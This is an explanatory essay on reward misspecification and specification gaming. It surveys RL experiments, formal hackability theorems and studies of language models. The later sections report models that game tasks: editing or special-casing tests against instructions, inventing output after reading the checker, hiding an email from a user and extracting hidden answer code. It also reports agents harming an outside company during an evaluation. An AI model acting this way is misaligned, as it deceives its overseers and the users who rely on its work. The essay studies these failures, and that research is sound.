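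## Experiments with systems that optimise

An experimenter who trains the same system twice with different objectives and compares the results can identify a cause more clearly than OpenAI could with GPT-4o. Most such experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that earned more. The reward is the agent's objective, so a researcher can deliberately put a flaw in it and observe the effect.

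### A boat race and a list of examples

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each turn to hit them as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. The agent did not finish the race, but it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

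The score was the wrong goal, and adding a rule that the boat must finish would not fix it, because the agent could still circle for points before finishing. OpenAI suggested that agents might learn from human demonstrations or feedback, or infer a reward from many similar games. It also warned that an inferred reward could be wrong. For example, an agent that had learned from racing games might treat driving off the road as a minor fault.

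Victoria Krakovna, first author of the article about the upturned red block, published a list of many similar cases, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, in 2018. She took them from several earlier lists and asked readers to send in more. She included only behaviour that was clearly a hack, not solutions that were merely poor. The list is good evidence that many kinds of objective and learning method can go wrong in this way but, like the incident collections, it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

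### Simulated traffic, insulin and epidemics

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately built flawed objectives. They used four simulations: road traffic, the blood glucose of a patient with type 1 diabetes, a COVID-19 epidemic in a population based on Austin, Texas, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each simulation they defined a true reward, representing what the designers want, and at least one proxy that differs from it, for a total of nine proxies. They trained agents on the proxies alone, then measured the agents' performance on both the proxy and the true reward.

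Some of the proxies used the right quantities but gave too little weight to one of them, such as harsh acceleration. Others measured something different, such as speed instead of journey time, or covered only part of the area, such as the road near a junction.

In one traffic simulation, cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which drivers go as fast as they can but slow down when close to the car ahead. The agent controls the acceleration of the automated cars, and receives the position and speed of each one and of the cars directly in front of and behind it. The true reward is higher when the average journey time is shorter and acceleration is gentler. The proxy reward replaces journey time with the average speed of all the cars, which seems like a similar measure.

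Agents with small neural networks merged, and the highway cars slowed down a little to let them in. Agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp and stayed there. A stopped car pulls the average speed down, but there are many more cars on the highway, and they all go faster when nobody merges. With 20 cars on the highway, one on the ramp and some invented speeds, the sums look like this:

| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car stops |
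|---|---|---|
| Speed of each highway car | 22 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Speed of the ramp car | 20 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Average speed | 21.9 m/s | 23.8 m/s |
| Time for the ramp car to travel 1 km | 50 seconds | It never arrives |

The glucose simulation is the closest of the four to an ordinary control loop. A sensor gives a noisy reading of the patient's glucose, and every five minutes the agent uses the past four hours of readings and doses to decide how much insulin to give. The proxy was a medical measure of the risk of a dangerous fall in glucose. The true reward was the expected cost of treatment, including insulin and hospital visits. Pan and colleagues priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. The larger networks lowered the risk further than the small ones but gave more insulin, and the total cost of treatment rose. An emergency visit cost as much as about 4,200 units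 of insulin, so the larger networks must have given more than that many extra units for each visit they avoided.

Many doctors would call this a success, since the patient was safer. Pan and colleagues chose cost as the true reward because they had in mind a poorer patient, who might accept more risk for cheaper treatment. That preference is reasonable, but whether the agent failed depends on whose wishes count, as it did with German petrol prices.

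The epidemic case has a similar weakness. Each day the agent received test results and chose whether to tighten, relax or keep the restrictions on social contact. The proxy covered health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger networks tightened the restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues treat the early tightening as a fault because people may resent restrictions when they see few signs of illness. The traffic case is the most convincing of the three because hardly anyone would want a car to stay parked on a ramp indefinitely.

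Four of the nine proxies did no such harm as the networks grew. One of them rewarded a Riverraid agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they also scored more points in the real game. Some agents, however, earned reward by exploiting a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of a level, where nothing could hit it.

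### Better agents and sudden changes

In the five harmful cases, larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. Since size is only a rough measure of ability, they also tried other improvements. Longer training on a Riverraid proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it. When traffic agents could set their acceleration more finely, their proxy reward stayed about the same but their true reward fell. In the epidemic simulation, testing more of the population gave the agent better information, but the true reward dropped slightly.

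Engineers normally expect a finer actuator or a better sensor to improve a control loop. These results suggest that such upgrades help only when the objective is sound. If so, a test of a crude controller is poor evidence of how a better one will behave, even if both have the same specification.

In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward fell abruptly at a certain network size and the agents began to behave quite differently. Pan and colleagues call these shifts phase transitions. The glucose agents showed no such drop. In the traffic case a sudden drop is not very surprising, because a car either merges or stays on the ramp, with little in between. Such drops are still a problem for anyone who extrapolates from tests on small networks, because those tests give little warning of them.

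Pan and colleagues also looked for ways to detect a bad agent without knowing its true reward. Their three detectors compared the agent's choices with those of a smaller agent that people had already checked. On at least one of the five tasks, each detector had less than a 60% chance of ranking a randomly chosen bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, compared with 50% for random guessing.

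### Penalising unfamiliar behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reused the traffic, epidemic and glucose simulations to study how an agent could use an imperfect proxy safely. In its glucose task, the patient's health was the true reward and the proxy prioritised the price of insulin, roughly the reverse of Pan and colleagues' setup. This version is easier to accept as a failure, because few people would endanger a patient to save on insulin.

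One definition of reward hacking starts with a base policy, an existing way of behaving such as ordinary human driving. Under this definition, a proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward when the agent follows the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did.

Average speed is a reasonable proxy in this sense. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journeys, and the link breaks only when a car stops for good on the ramp, which people hardly ever do. Pan and colleagues reported a negative correlation for this task, but they measured it in the situations their own agents reached. In most of their other cases, the correlation stayed positive even while the true reward fell. A strong correlation in past records therefore does not by itself make a proxy safe to optimise.

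Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much the true reward changes:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D))

Here r is the correlation under the base policy. Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward in question. D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much the agent's mix of situations and actions differs from the base policy's. It is zero when the two mixes are the same, and grows quickly as the agent does things that are rare under the base policy.

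Suppose that r is 0.8, so √(1 − r²) is 0.6, and that the agent raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If D is 1, the true reward rises by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or half a standard deviation. If D is 4, the lower bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8, or −0.25, so the true reward may fall by up to a quarter of a standard deviation. The formula gives no guarantee about behaviour that the base policy never shows.

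The obvious remedy is to train the agent on the proxy minus a penalty for straying from the base policy. Chatbot developers already use such a penalty, but it compares only the actions the two policies would choose in a given situation. Laidlaw and colleagues also compare the situations the policies lead to. This matters in the glucose task, where a controller can give slightly less insulin than usual at every step. Each action looks almost normal, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

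The table gives the true reward in each simulation, where closer to zero is better. Each figure is the median of five training runs at the best penalty strength that Laidlaw and colleagues found.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, with a penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
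| Proxy, with a penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the traffic and glucose tasks, the penalty on situations and actions produced about 85% as much improvement over the base policy as training on the true reward did. In the epidemic task, it produced only 11% as much, and the best of the other penalties produced 21%.

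Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strength using the true reward, which a designer usually can't measure. In the traffic task, results at half that strength varied enormously between runs. At a quarter of it, most agents did nearly as badly as they had with no penalty. The method also needs a decent base policy, which is easier to find for driving than for a task nobody has done before.

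A similar test on a chatbot used a large model's ratings as the true reward and a small model's ratings as the proxy. The researchers did not train a chatbot on the large model's ratings for comparison, because they found that with enough optimisation it could exploit those ratings too.

### Traders that learn to hold back

A learning system can also do harm when its objective is exactly what its owner wants. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several speculators have private information about an asset and each tries to maximise its own profit. The market is a version of the economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model (Yang, 2025). Other people trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, and the price responds to everyone's combined orders. The speculators use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning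 that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. They repeat the trading game until their behaviour settles.

Informed traders have a reason to be cautious, because heavy buying raises the price and reveals what they know. Suppose two traders know that an asset is worth $10 more than its price, each lot they buy raises the price by $1, and they pay the final price for every lot. (The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out how a real market would interpret the orders.) If both buy 2.5 lots, each earns $12.50. But either could then earn $14.06 by buying 3.75 lots instead, leaving the other with $9.38. If each does the best it can given what the other is doing, both buy about 3.3 lots and each earns $11.11, which is the competitive level. To keep earning more than that, each trader has to pass up an immediate gain.

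The simulated speculators earned more than the competitive level without any agreement or means of communicating. Dou and colleagues found two mechanisms. In the first, the traders learn a price-trigger strategy, in which they trade cautiously until the price suggests that someone has traded less cautiously for extra profit, and then trade aggressively, which punishes the deviation. This happens when there is little random trading and many investors ignore information about the asset. Random trading presumably has to be low so that the traders can tell from the price whether anyone has deviated.

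The second mechanism, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning, comes from a flaw in learning. A large order exposes the trader to a bigger loss if the price moves the wrong way. After a few unlucky results, a learner may stop placing large orders, even though they would have earned good profits on average. It seldom tries them again, so it doesn't discover its mistake. Because all the traders learn in the same way, they all become too cautious, and they all profit from it. An earlier version of the paper concluded that "both artificial intelligence and stupidity" can make prices less informative and trading harder.

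The second mechanism would be a problem for regulators, because traders that had merely stopped trying large orders too early punish nobody and so would pass the test that Clark and Ershov proposed.

Aaron Brown's Bloomberg column *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025) objected to the word "collusion". Brown argued that collusion requires a secret agreement, and that by the Wharton paper's own account there was none. His point about the word is fair and matters legally, but it doesn't affect the finding that profits rose above the competitive level.

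The simulation shows what the programs had learned, which the study of German petrol stations did not. But it provides little evidence of how common the effect is on real exchanges, where firms use different and more elaborate programs. The second mechanism might be weaker if the firms all learned in different ways. In any case, the speculators' owners would have no reason to complain, and neither did the owners of the petrol stations.

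### Language models on tasks with a loophole

Recent experiments have tested language models that people use. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, set up eight tasks in which a model could score well by doing something it clearly should not. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, largely on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer can check.

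| Task | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Leaving out the link for rating the service more often with angry customers than with friendly ones |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Keeping from the user an email that recommends a different assistant |
| Sales | Reaching the quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Coding, easy problems | Passing every test, including one that is wrong |
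| Coding, hard problems | The same |
| Multiple choice, scores revealed | Picking a wrong answer that the model has learned will score highly |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Picking a bad action that promises a high reward |

In the data-entry task, for example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was supposed to summarise an article but found that the file was empty. It read the program that would check its work, which tested only the format of the answers, and then made up a summary in the right format.

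Every model gamed most of the tasks at least some of the time. On average, Grok 4 did so most often, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. The newest models in the study, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from 2025, so the ranking may not hold for later models.

To find out whether training was responsible, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of published models, each consisting of a version from before reinforcement learning and one from after. The later model gamed more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned from other models' written reasoning. On average, the rate rose by 301% on the coding tasks and by 43% on the others, which is consistent with models carrying over behaviour from the coding problems they trained on.

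This comparison is harder to interpret than Laidlaw and colleagues' change of reward, because training also made the models more capable. Some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to game them, so part of the increase may reflect a greater ability to game tasks rather than a greater tendency to do so. Increasing reasoning effort had a weaker effect. All six models in that comparison gamed somewhat more at high effort than at low, but for three the difference was within the margin of error.

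When a task was impossible, telling the models that they could give up or skip it greatly reduced gaming by the OpenAI models and Grok, but had little effect on the others and sometimes made them slightly worse. Explicitly telling the models not to use the particular loophole reduced gaming by every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. This instruction brought gaming close to zero in the sales task but had less effect in coding. Like adding a missing constraint to a specification, it requires somebody to know about the loophole first.

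### ImpossibleBench

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured the same tendency in coding, using a test that leaves less doubt about what counts as an instance. They altered the tests in two existing sets of programming problems so that they contradicted the written instructions. A test that expected the answer 4 might now expect 5, or the tests might require both. No program can follow the instructions and also pass, so any pass shows that the model has put passing the tests ahead of following the instructions. In the main experiments, the researchers told the models to stop and explain if they found a faulty test.

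On problems from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks whose tests had one altered answer and 54% of those whose tests had contradictory answers. On smaller, self-contained problems, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one altered answer. Some models edited the tests, although they had been told not to. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, or an object that evaluated as equal to anything it was compared with.

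Zhong and colleagues then changed one condition at a time:

- Wording made a large difference on the smaller problems with contradictory tests. GPT-5 passed 92% of them under the loosest instructions and 1% under the strictest. The 92% is hard to interpret, though, because the loosest instructions asked for both a correct program and a pass on every test.
- Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but made the models worse at ordinary problems. Letting them read the tests without changing them avoided most of that cost. Like an interlock, it blocked one bad action, and it left the other tricks available.
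- An option to stop and ask for a person cut GPT-5's rate on the contradictory tests from 54% to 9%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%. It helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

The last result suggests that some of the cheating came from the task's setup, which gave the models several attempts and told them after each one which tests had failed. Like the A320's crew at Warsaw, the models had no formal way out of a situation that the designers of an ordinary task would not have planned for.

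More capable models generally cheated more, as in Pan and colleagues' simulations, but the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, so training can evidently reduce cheating. Detecting it afterwards is harder. When Zhong and colleagues used other language models to detect cheating, the models found 86–89% of cases in the small problems but only 42–65% in the larger ones. They missed some cases that came with a plausible justification, such as a claim that the wrong behaviour was there to support older software.

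### One model, three scores

A benchmark score is a proxy for what a model can do. METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, had trouble with this proxy when it examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

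METR (2026) detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR therefore scored the same set of runs in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
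| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The usual rule, which counts cheats as failures, is too harsh if the model could have solved some of the tasks honestly, and counting cheats as successes is too generous. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

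METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It added that if later models cheat much less, they may have learned to avoid detection, which would make a falling rate of cheating on tests like these ambiguous.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation harmed an outside company, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored them, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

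### From test rates to rates of harm

Experiments are the best evidence that an objective causes a behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues changed the reward in a traffic simulation while keeping the roads and the other drivers the same, and the result went from −57.38 to −0.93. Nobody could rerun the Lion Air flight or the flash crash this way. Zhong and colleagues similarly tested a change in the instructions by adding an option to stop.

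Estimating a rate of harm in use from these experiments is much harder. The researchers planted the flaws, so the results show what happens when an objective is flawed, but not how many real objectives are. If one coding task in a thousand had a test that contradicted its instructions, a cheating rate of 54% on those tasks would mean about one cheat in every 1,850 tasks overall, compared with about one in 19 if one task in ten had such a test. The rate of harm would be lower than the rate of cheating, because not every cheat does harm.

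The rate in a test also depends on how long the test goes on. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, sets this out with a simple model. Let e be the probability that an agent does something out of bounds on a given attempt. Let h be the probability that the task ends on that attempt for any reason, whether the agent finishes properly, stops safely or goes out of bounds. If both stay constant, the probability that the agent has gone out of bounds within K attempts is

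(e/h) × (1 − (1 − h)^K)

With e at 2% and h at 5%, that comes to 2% for one attempt, 16% for ten and 37% for fifty. Evaluators who allow different numbers of attempts could therefore report very different figures for the same agent on the same task.

Bouke also divides e into two parts, the chance that the agent tries something out of bounds and the chance that its surroundings let it succeed. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating became almost impossible, so the low rate is weak evidence about whether the models would still have tried. A model that is harmless on a locked-down computer could be dangerous on one with careless permissions. Bouke reviewed 22 incidents involving AI agents and 102 evaluations, published between January 2025 and September 2026. In 20 of the incidents, the surroundings had let the action succeed. Only 20 of the evaluations recorded violations and safe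 stops as separate outcomes, and none reported everything needed to estimate the model's probabilities.

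## What theory proves about incomplete objectives

A theorem, unlike an experiment, can cover every flawed objective of a certain kind, including ones nobody has tried, but it applies only where its assumptions hold.

### Leaving out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. As an invented example, suppose a factory has 10 units of resources to divide between throughput, t, and a safety margin, s. The true value is √t + √s, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The machine's objective is throughput alone.

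| Throughput | Safety margin | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The factory starts at (2, 8), which is too cautious, so the machine's first changes improve it. Beyond (5, 5), each extra unit of throughput reduces safety by more than the throughput is worth, and by (8, 2) the factory is no better off than at the start. The machine continues to (10, 0) because its objective is still rising. An engineer who tested the machine only as far as (5, 5) would have seen throughput and true value rise together.

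The theorem extends this to any number of attributes, under these assumptions:

- People want more of every attribute, but resources are limited.
- The objective never changes, rises with every attribute it mentions and omits at least one.
- The machine continues until its objective is as high as it can go, or rises without limit.
- Trade-offs eventually turn bad, so that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than any level one cares to name.
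- An omitted attribute can fall far enough to do that much damage.

True value then ends up below the chosen level, whatever method of optimisation the machine uses.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions about trade-offs and how far an attribute can fall. In the factory, the safety margin can't go below zero, so true value never drops below 3.16. If the margin could go negative and each unit below zero subtracted one point, a throughput of 20 with a margin of −10 would be worth −5.53, and true value could fall without limit. If true value were instead 3t + s, with no diminishing returns, putting everything into throughput would be the right choice and would raise true value from 14 to 30.

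Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two remedies. The first is to have the machine keep the omitted attributes constant, which prevents this kind of damage and makes any gain in its objective a real gain. In the factory, however, all 10 units are in use, so the machine would be stuck at (2, 8).

People can instead revise the objective as the machine works. At (2, 8) a little more throughput is worth about twice as much as a little more safety, so throughput is a sensible target for a while. At (5, 5) they are worth the same, and somebody should stop the machine. Improvement is guaranteed only if the machine doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. The second condition is hard for trading programs to meet, since the steepest part of the 2010 flash crash lasted about 15 seconds.

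### When two reward functions can disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether an improvement in a proxy could ever make things worse by the true reward. They compare policies, a policy being a complete rule for how to act in every situation. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under one reward function, and J₂(π) the total under another. The pair of reward functions is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

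J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A pair is unhackable if no such policies exist. Some pairs are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. The two functions may be equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order, or one may be trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same total.

Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, this proxy is unhackable. A plan that scores higher on the proxy cleans at least one more of those two rooms and can lose at most the kitchen, so the true reward never falls. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though its true reward is lower.

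Stochastic policies, which choose actions partly by chance, change the result for the proxy that rewards cleaning two rooms. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, every day, for a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Another cleans the kitchen every day and the attic with 90% probability, for an average proxy reward of 0.9 and an average true reward of 1.9. The worse policy now gets the higher proxy reward. With stochastic policies, a very small gain in proxy reward can come with a large loss in what the proxy omits.

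The theorem says that, over the set of all stochastic policies, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial must be equivalent. (The paper's abstract says that one of the two must be constant, which leaves out the equivalent pairs.) The proof uses the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum:

J(π) = sum of R(state, action) × F(state, action)

R is the reward for taking an action in a state, and F is how often the policy takes that action there, with later occasions counting for less. Each reward function therefore acts like a slope over the space of possible F values. Unless two slopes point the same way, a slight change of policy can raise the score on one reward function and lower it on the other. This is true even among policies that score nearly the best on the proxy, because slight changes in every direction are still possible.

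The result covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. It changes if the set of policies is finite, as when the robot can't choose actions at random. A finite set leaves gaps between policies, so a designer can usually adjust a reward function until two policies tie without reversing the order of any others. Skalse and colleagues concluded that if at least two policies behave differently, every reward function has a non-trivial counterpart that is unhackable with respect to it but not equivalent to it.

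*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by requiring that the policies' F values do not all lie on one line. The F values of two policies always lie on a line, and a second reward function can only rank the two policies the same way, reverse them or tie them. The correction excludes few cases of interest. A bigger practical difficulty is that, to find the safe proxy, the designer has to know how the true reward ranks the policies.

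The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy is hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if the loss is tiny and training would never reach either policy. The definition also counts policies that score badly on the proxy but do great good, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. A hackable proxy therefore doesn't always lead to reward hacking, and four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies did no harm as the networks grew.

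Later work gets more useful guarantees by comparing fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares only a reference policy and the best policy under a repaired proxy, and proves that, under its assumptions, the proxy does not rank the worse one higher. The lower bound that Laidlaw and colleagues proved also concerns improvement over a single base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on that work and describes how the penalty for straying from the base policy should grow as the correlation between proxy and true reward weakens. However, a designer can't measure that correlation without measuring the true reward.

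### False beliefs and formal proofs

A machine may also have the right objective but a false model of the world, much as the A320's designers relied on a false assumption about wheel load. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory to this case. It defines two models of how actions change the world as exploitable if one policy ranks above another under the first model but below it under the second. Over large sets of policies, exploitation is again essentially unavoidable. Limiting the policies to a finite set offers less protection than it does for rewards, because the conditions that guarantee a reward function an unhackable partner do not guarantee a world model an unexploitable one. The paper also proves that, under a looser definition that tolerates small losses, a machine is safe if it plans only a limited distance ahead.

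Any disagreement of this kind between two models can be restated as one between two reward functions, though the reverse isn't always possible. Similarly, one could describe the hospital software's fault as either a false assumption about costs or a wrong goal.

Formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, can be very good at finding implementation errors, but it does not remove either problem. Anyone who had tried to prove that the Therac-25's software always checked the turntable before turning on the beam would have found the counter that returned to zero on every 256th pass. But such a proof does not show that the specification meets the requirement, which is Jackson's entailment condition. Engineers can prove that too, if they write the domain assumptions and the requirement in a formal language. They still have to find out by other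 means whether the assumptions are true and whether the requirement is what people want. A fully verified version of the A320's braking logic would still have kept the spoilers shut for the same nine seconds at Warsaw.

### Gaps in contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses an analogy from economics and law, rather than a theorem, to explain why people always leave something out of an objective. A complete contract would specify what each party receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Nobody can write one in practice, because people can't foresee every circumstance, thinking through the ones they can foresee takes a lot of effort, and a court can't verify some of the things that matter. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas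 next Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

Designers of objectives face similar limits, and they may also want things that nobody knows how to turn into a workable reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Their conclusion describes design work persuasively, but it doesn't prove that every misspecified reward is harmful.

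Law and custom fill many of the gaps in agreements between people. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving boxes across a room. The robot will probably knock over a vase in its path, because its objective doesn't mention the vase and so gives it no value. A person hired on the same terms would walk round the vase, even though their contract doesn't mention it either. They know that the employer could charge them for the damage or dismiss them, that others would criticise them, and that they would feel guilty. Both sides can sign an incomplete contract because they have a fair idea of how a court or their neighbours would fill the gaps.

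A general rule against disturbing things would be a poor substitute, because the vase hardly matters if the boxes hold equipment that a hospital urgently needs. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore suggest that AI systems will need a way to consult human norms, rather than a fixed list of them. A current language model could probably explain why the vase matters, but models have cheated on coding tests against explicit instructions, which suggests that such knowledge isn't enough. Simpler devices rely on a pilot or operator to handle what their specifications omit, and that person may have neither the time nor the information to do so.

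The economics of contracts also gives a reason for caution about adding measurements. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on jobs in which an employer can measure only some of the tasks. Teachers paid by test results may do more test practice and less creative teaching, so a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, if nobody can measure the safety margin in the factory, a weaker reward for throughput might be better than a strong one.

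### How much harm to expect

The theorems give little information about how large or how likely a loss will be. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) examines one factor that affects the size of the loss, namely how often the true goal and the proxy's error take extreme values. For example, an employer might hire only the top scorer among thousands of applicants. Such strict selection works well if very high scores come mainly from exceptional ability, but it achieves little if they come mainly from marking errors, and it can do harm if large errors tend to go with low ability. In the paper's results, optimising a proxy is likewise useful in some settings, useless in others and harmful in the rest.

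The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward hacking in large AI models rarely looks like a complete collapse. More often, a model learns to look good to the person or system evaluating it. That may limit the immediate damage, but it also makes the fault harder to notice.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a much darker conclusion about very capable systems. They accept that most known reward hacking is benign and that designers can usually fix it. Their theorem concerns an agent that understands its environment fully and maximises a fixed objective based only on outcomes. To keep true value above a safety threshold V, the objective must contain at least this many bits of information about what people want:

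(1/p) × D(V, v)

Here p is the best average chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome. In a complicated world p is tiny, so the objective has to rank very many alternatives correctly. The number v is, roughly, the value an agent would produce by maximising an objective unrelated to human wishes. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart V and v are, and grows without limit as v approaches zero.

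If p is one in a million, V is 0.5 and v is 0.01, then D is about 2.3 bits. The minimum is 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is hardly prohibitive. For the minimum to reach a terabyte with the same p and V, v would have to be about 2 to the power of −16 million. Marklund and colleagues do expect v to be extremely close to zero, because they think almost all the outcomes a powerful agent could produce would be terrible. They may be right, but this is an assumption about the world that the theorem doesn't prove.

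The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. But someone who objects to one broken vase will probably object to the next. A second version lets groups of similar outcomes share a value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement could remain enormous. However, that version still treats different groups as unrelated.

They also prove that limiting the agent can help. Even with very little information, some combination of objective and degree of optimisation does better than an agent with no information, provided that the baseline leaves some room for improvement. As in the factory, moderate optimisation can help where unlimited optimisation would do harm, but the proof does not show how to find the point at which to stop.

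These results barely apply to a device that follows a fixed rule. A thermostat has only one policy, so two reward functions can't rank its policies differently, and it stops heating when the reading is high enough. The theorems might apply to the company that makes a device, if its engineers keep revising the design to improve one measurement. But MCAS pushed the plane's nose down because of a false reading from one sensor, without any such search.

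## Whether these failures and specification gaming are the same problem

Although MCAS did not search for anything, its specification relied on a false assumption and lacked constraints, as did the flawed objectives in the experiments. If these shared gaps make such accidents the same problem as specification gaming, then decades of accident reports are evidence about AI systems, and the safeguards that engineers developed for older machines should work for AI too.

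### The argument for continuity

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In both kinds of failure, what people stated differs from what they wanted.
2. The difference comes from details that nobody thought to state.
3. Accidents in older automated systems are therefore evidence about AI systems.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) supports the first premise with a case from AI-written software. An AI agent had the task of speeding up a key-value store, a program that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it gained the speed by not storing the values. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program could recreate each one when asked.

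Krentsel and colleagues find two gaps here. The requirements did not state that the store must keep whatever its users give it, and the tests relied on real values being as predictable as the test values. In Jackson's terms, these are a missing constraint and a false domain assumption. Krentsel and colleagues say both kinds of gap are much older than AI agents.

The second premise fits an example from Krakovna and colleagues, in which a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argue that the underlying problem is "a failure of abstraction", because the designers had made incorrect assumptions about the simulator's physics. To show that this problem is not limited to simulators, they compare it to a traffic system whose designers assume that the routing equipment has no bugs or security holes, but don't write this down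 because it does not occur to them. The A320's designers likewise relied on a simplified picture of landing.

But the second premise is too strong as a general claim. Uber chose its one-second braking delay deliberately, and outsiders had asked AECL for an independent check on the Therac-25's turntable. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that people usually knew about the hazards before a disaster and failed to act for organisational, political or economic reasons. "Usually" is hard to verify, because the paper covers famous disasters and warnings are easier to find after an accident. It also describes a case that fits the premise better, in which the developers of the hospital software were worried about bias but did not see that using cost as a proxy would hide it.

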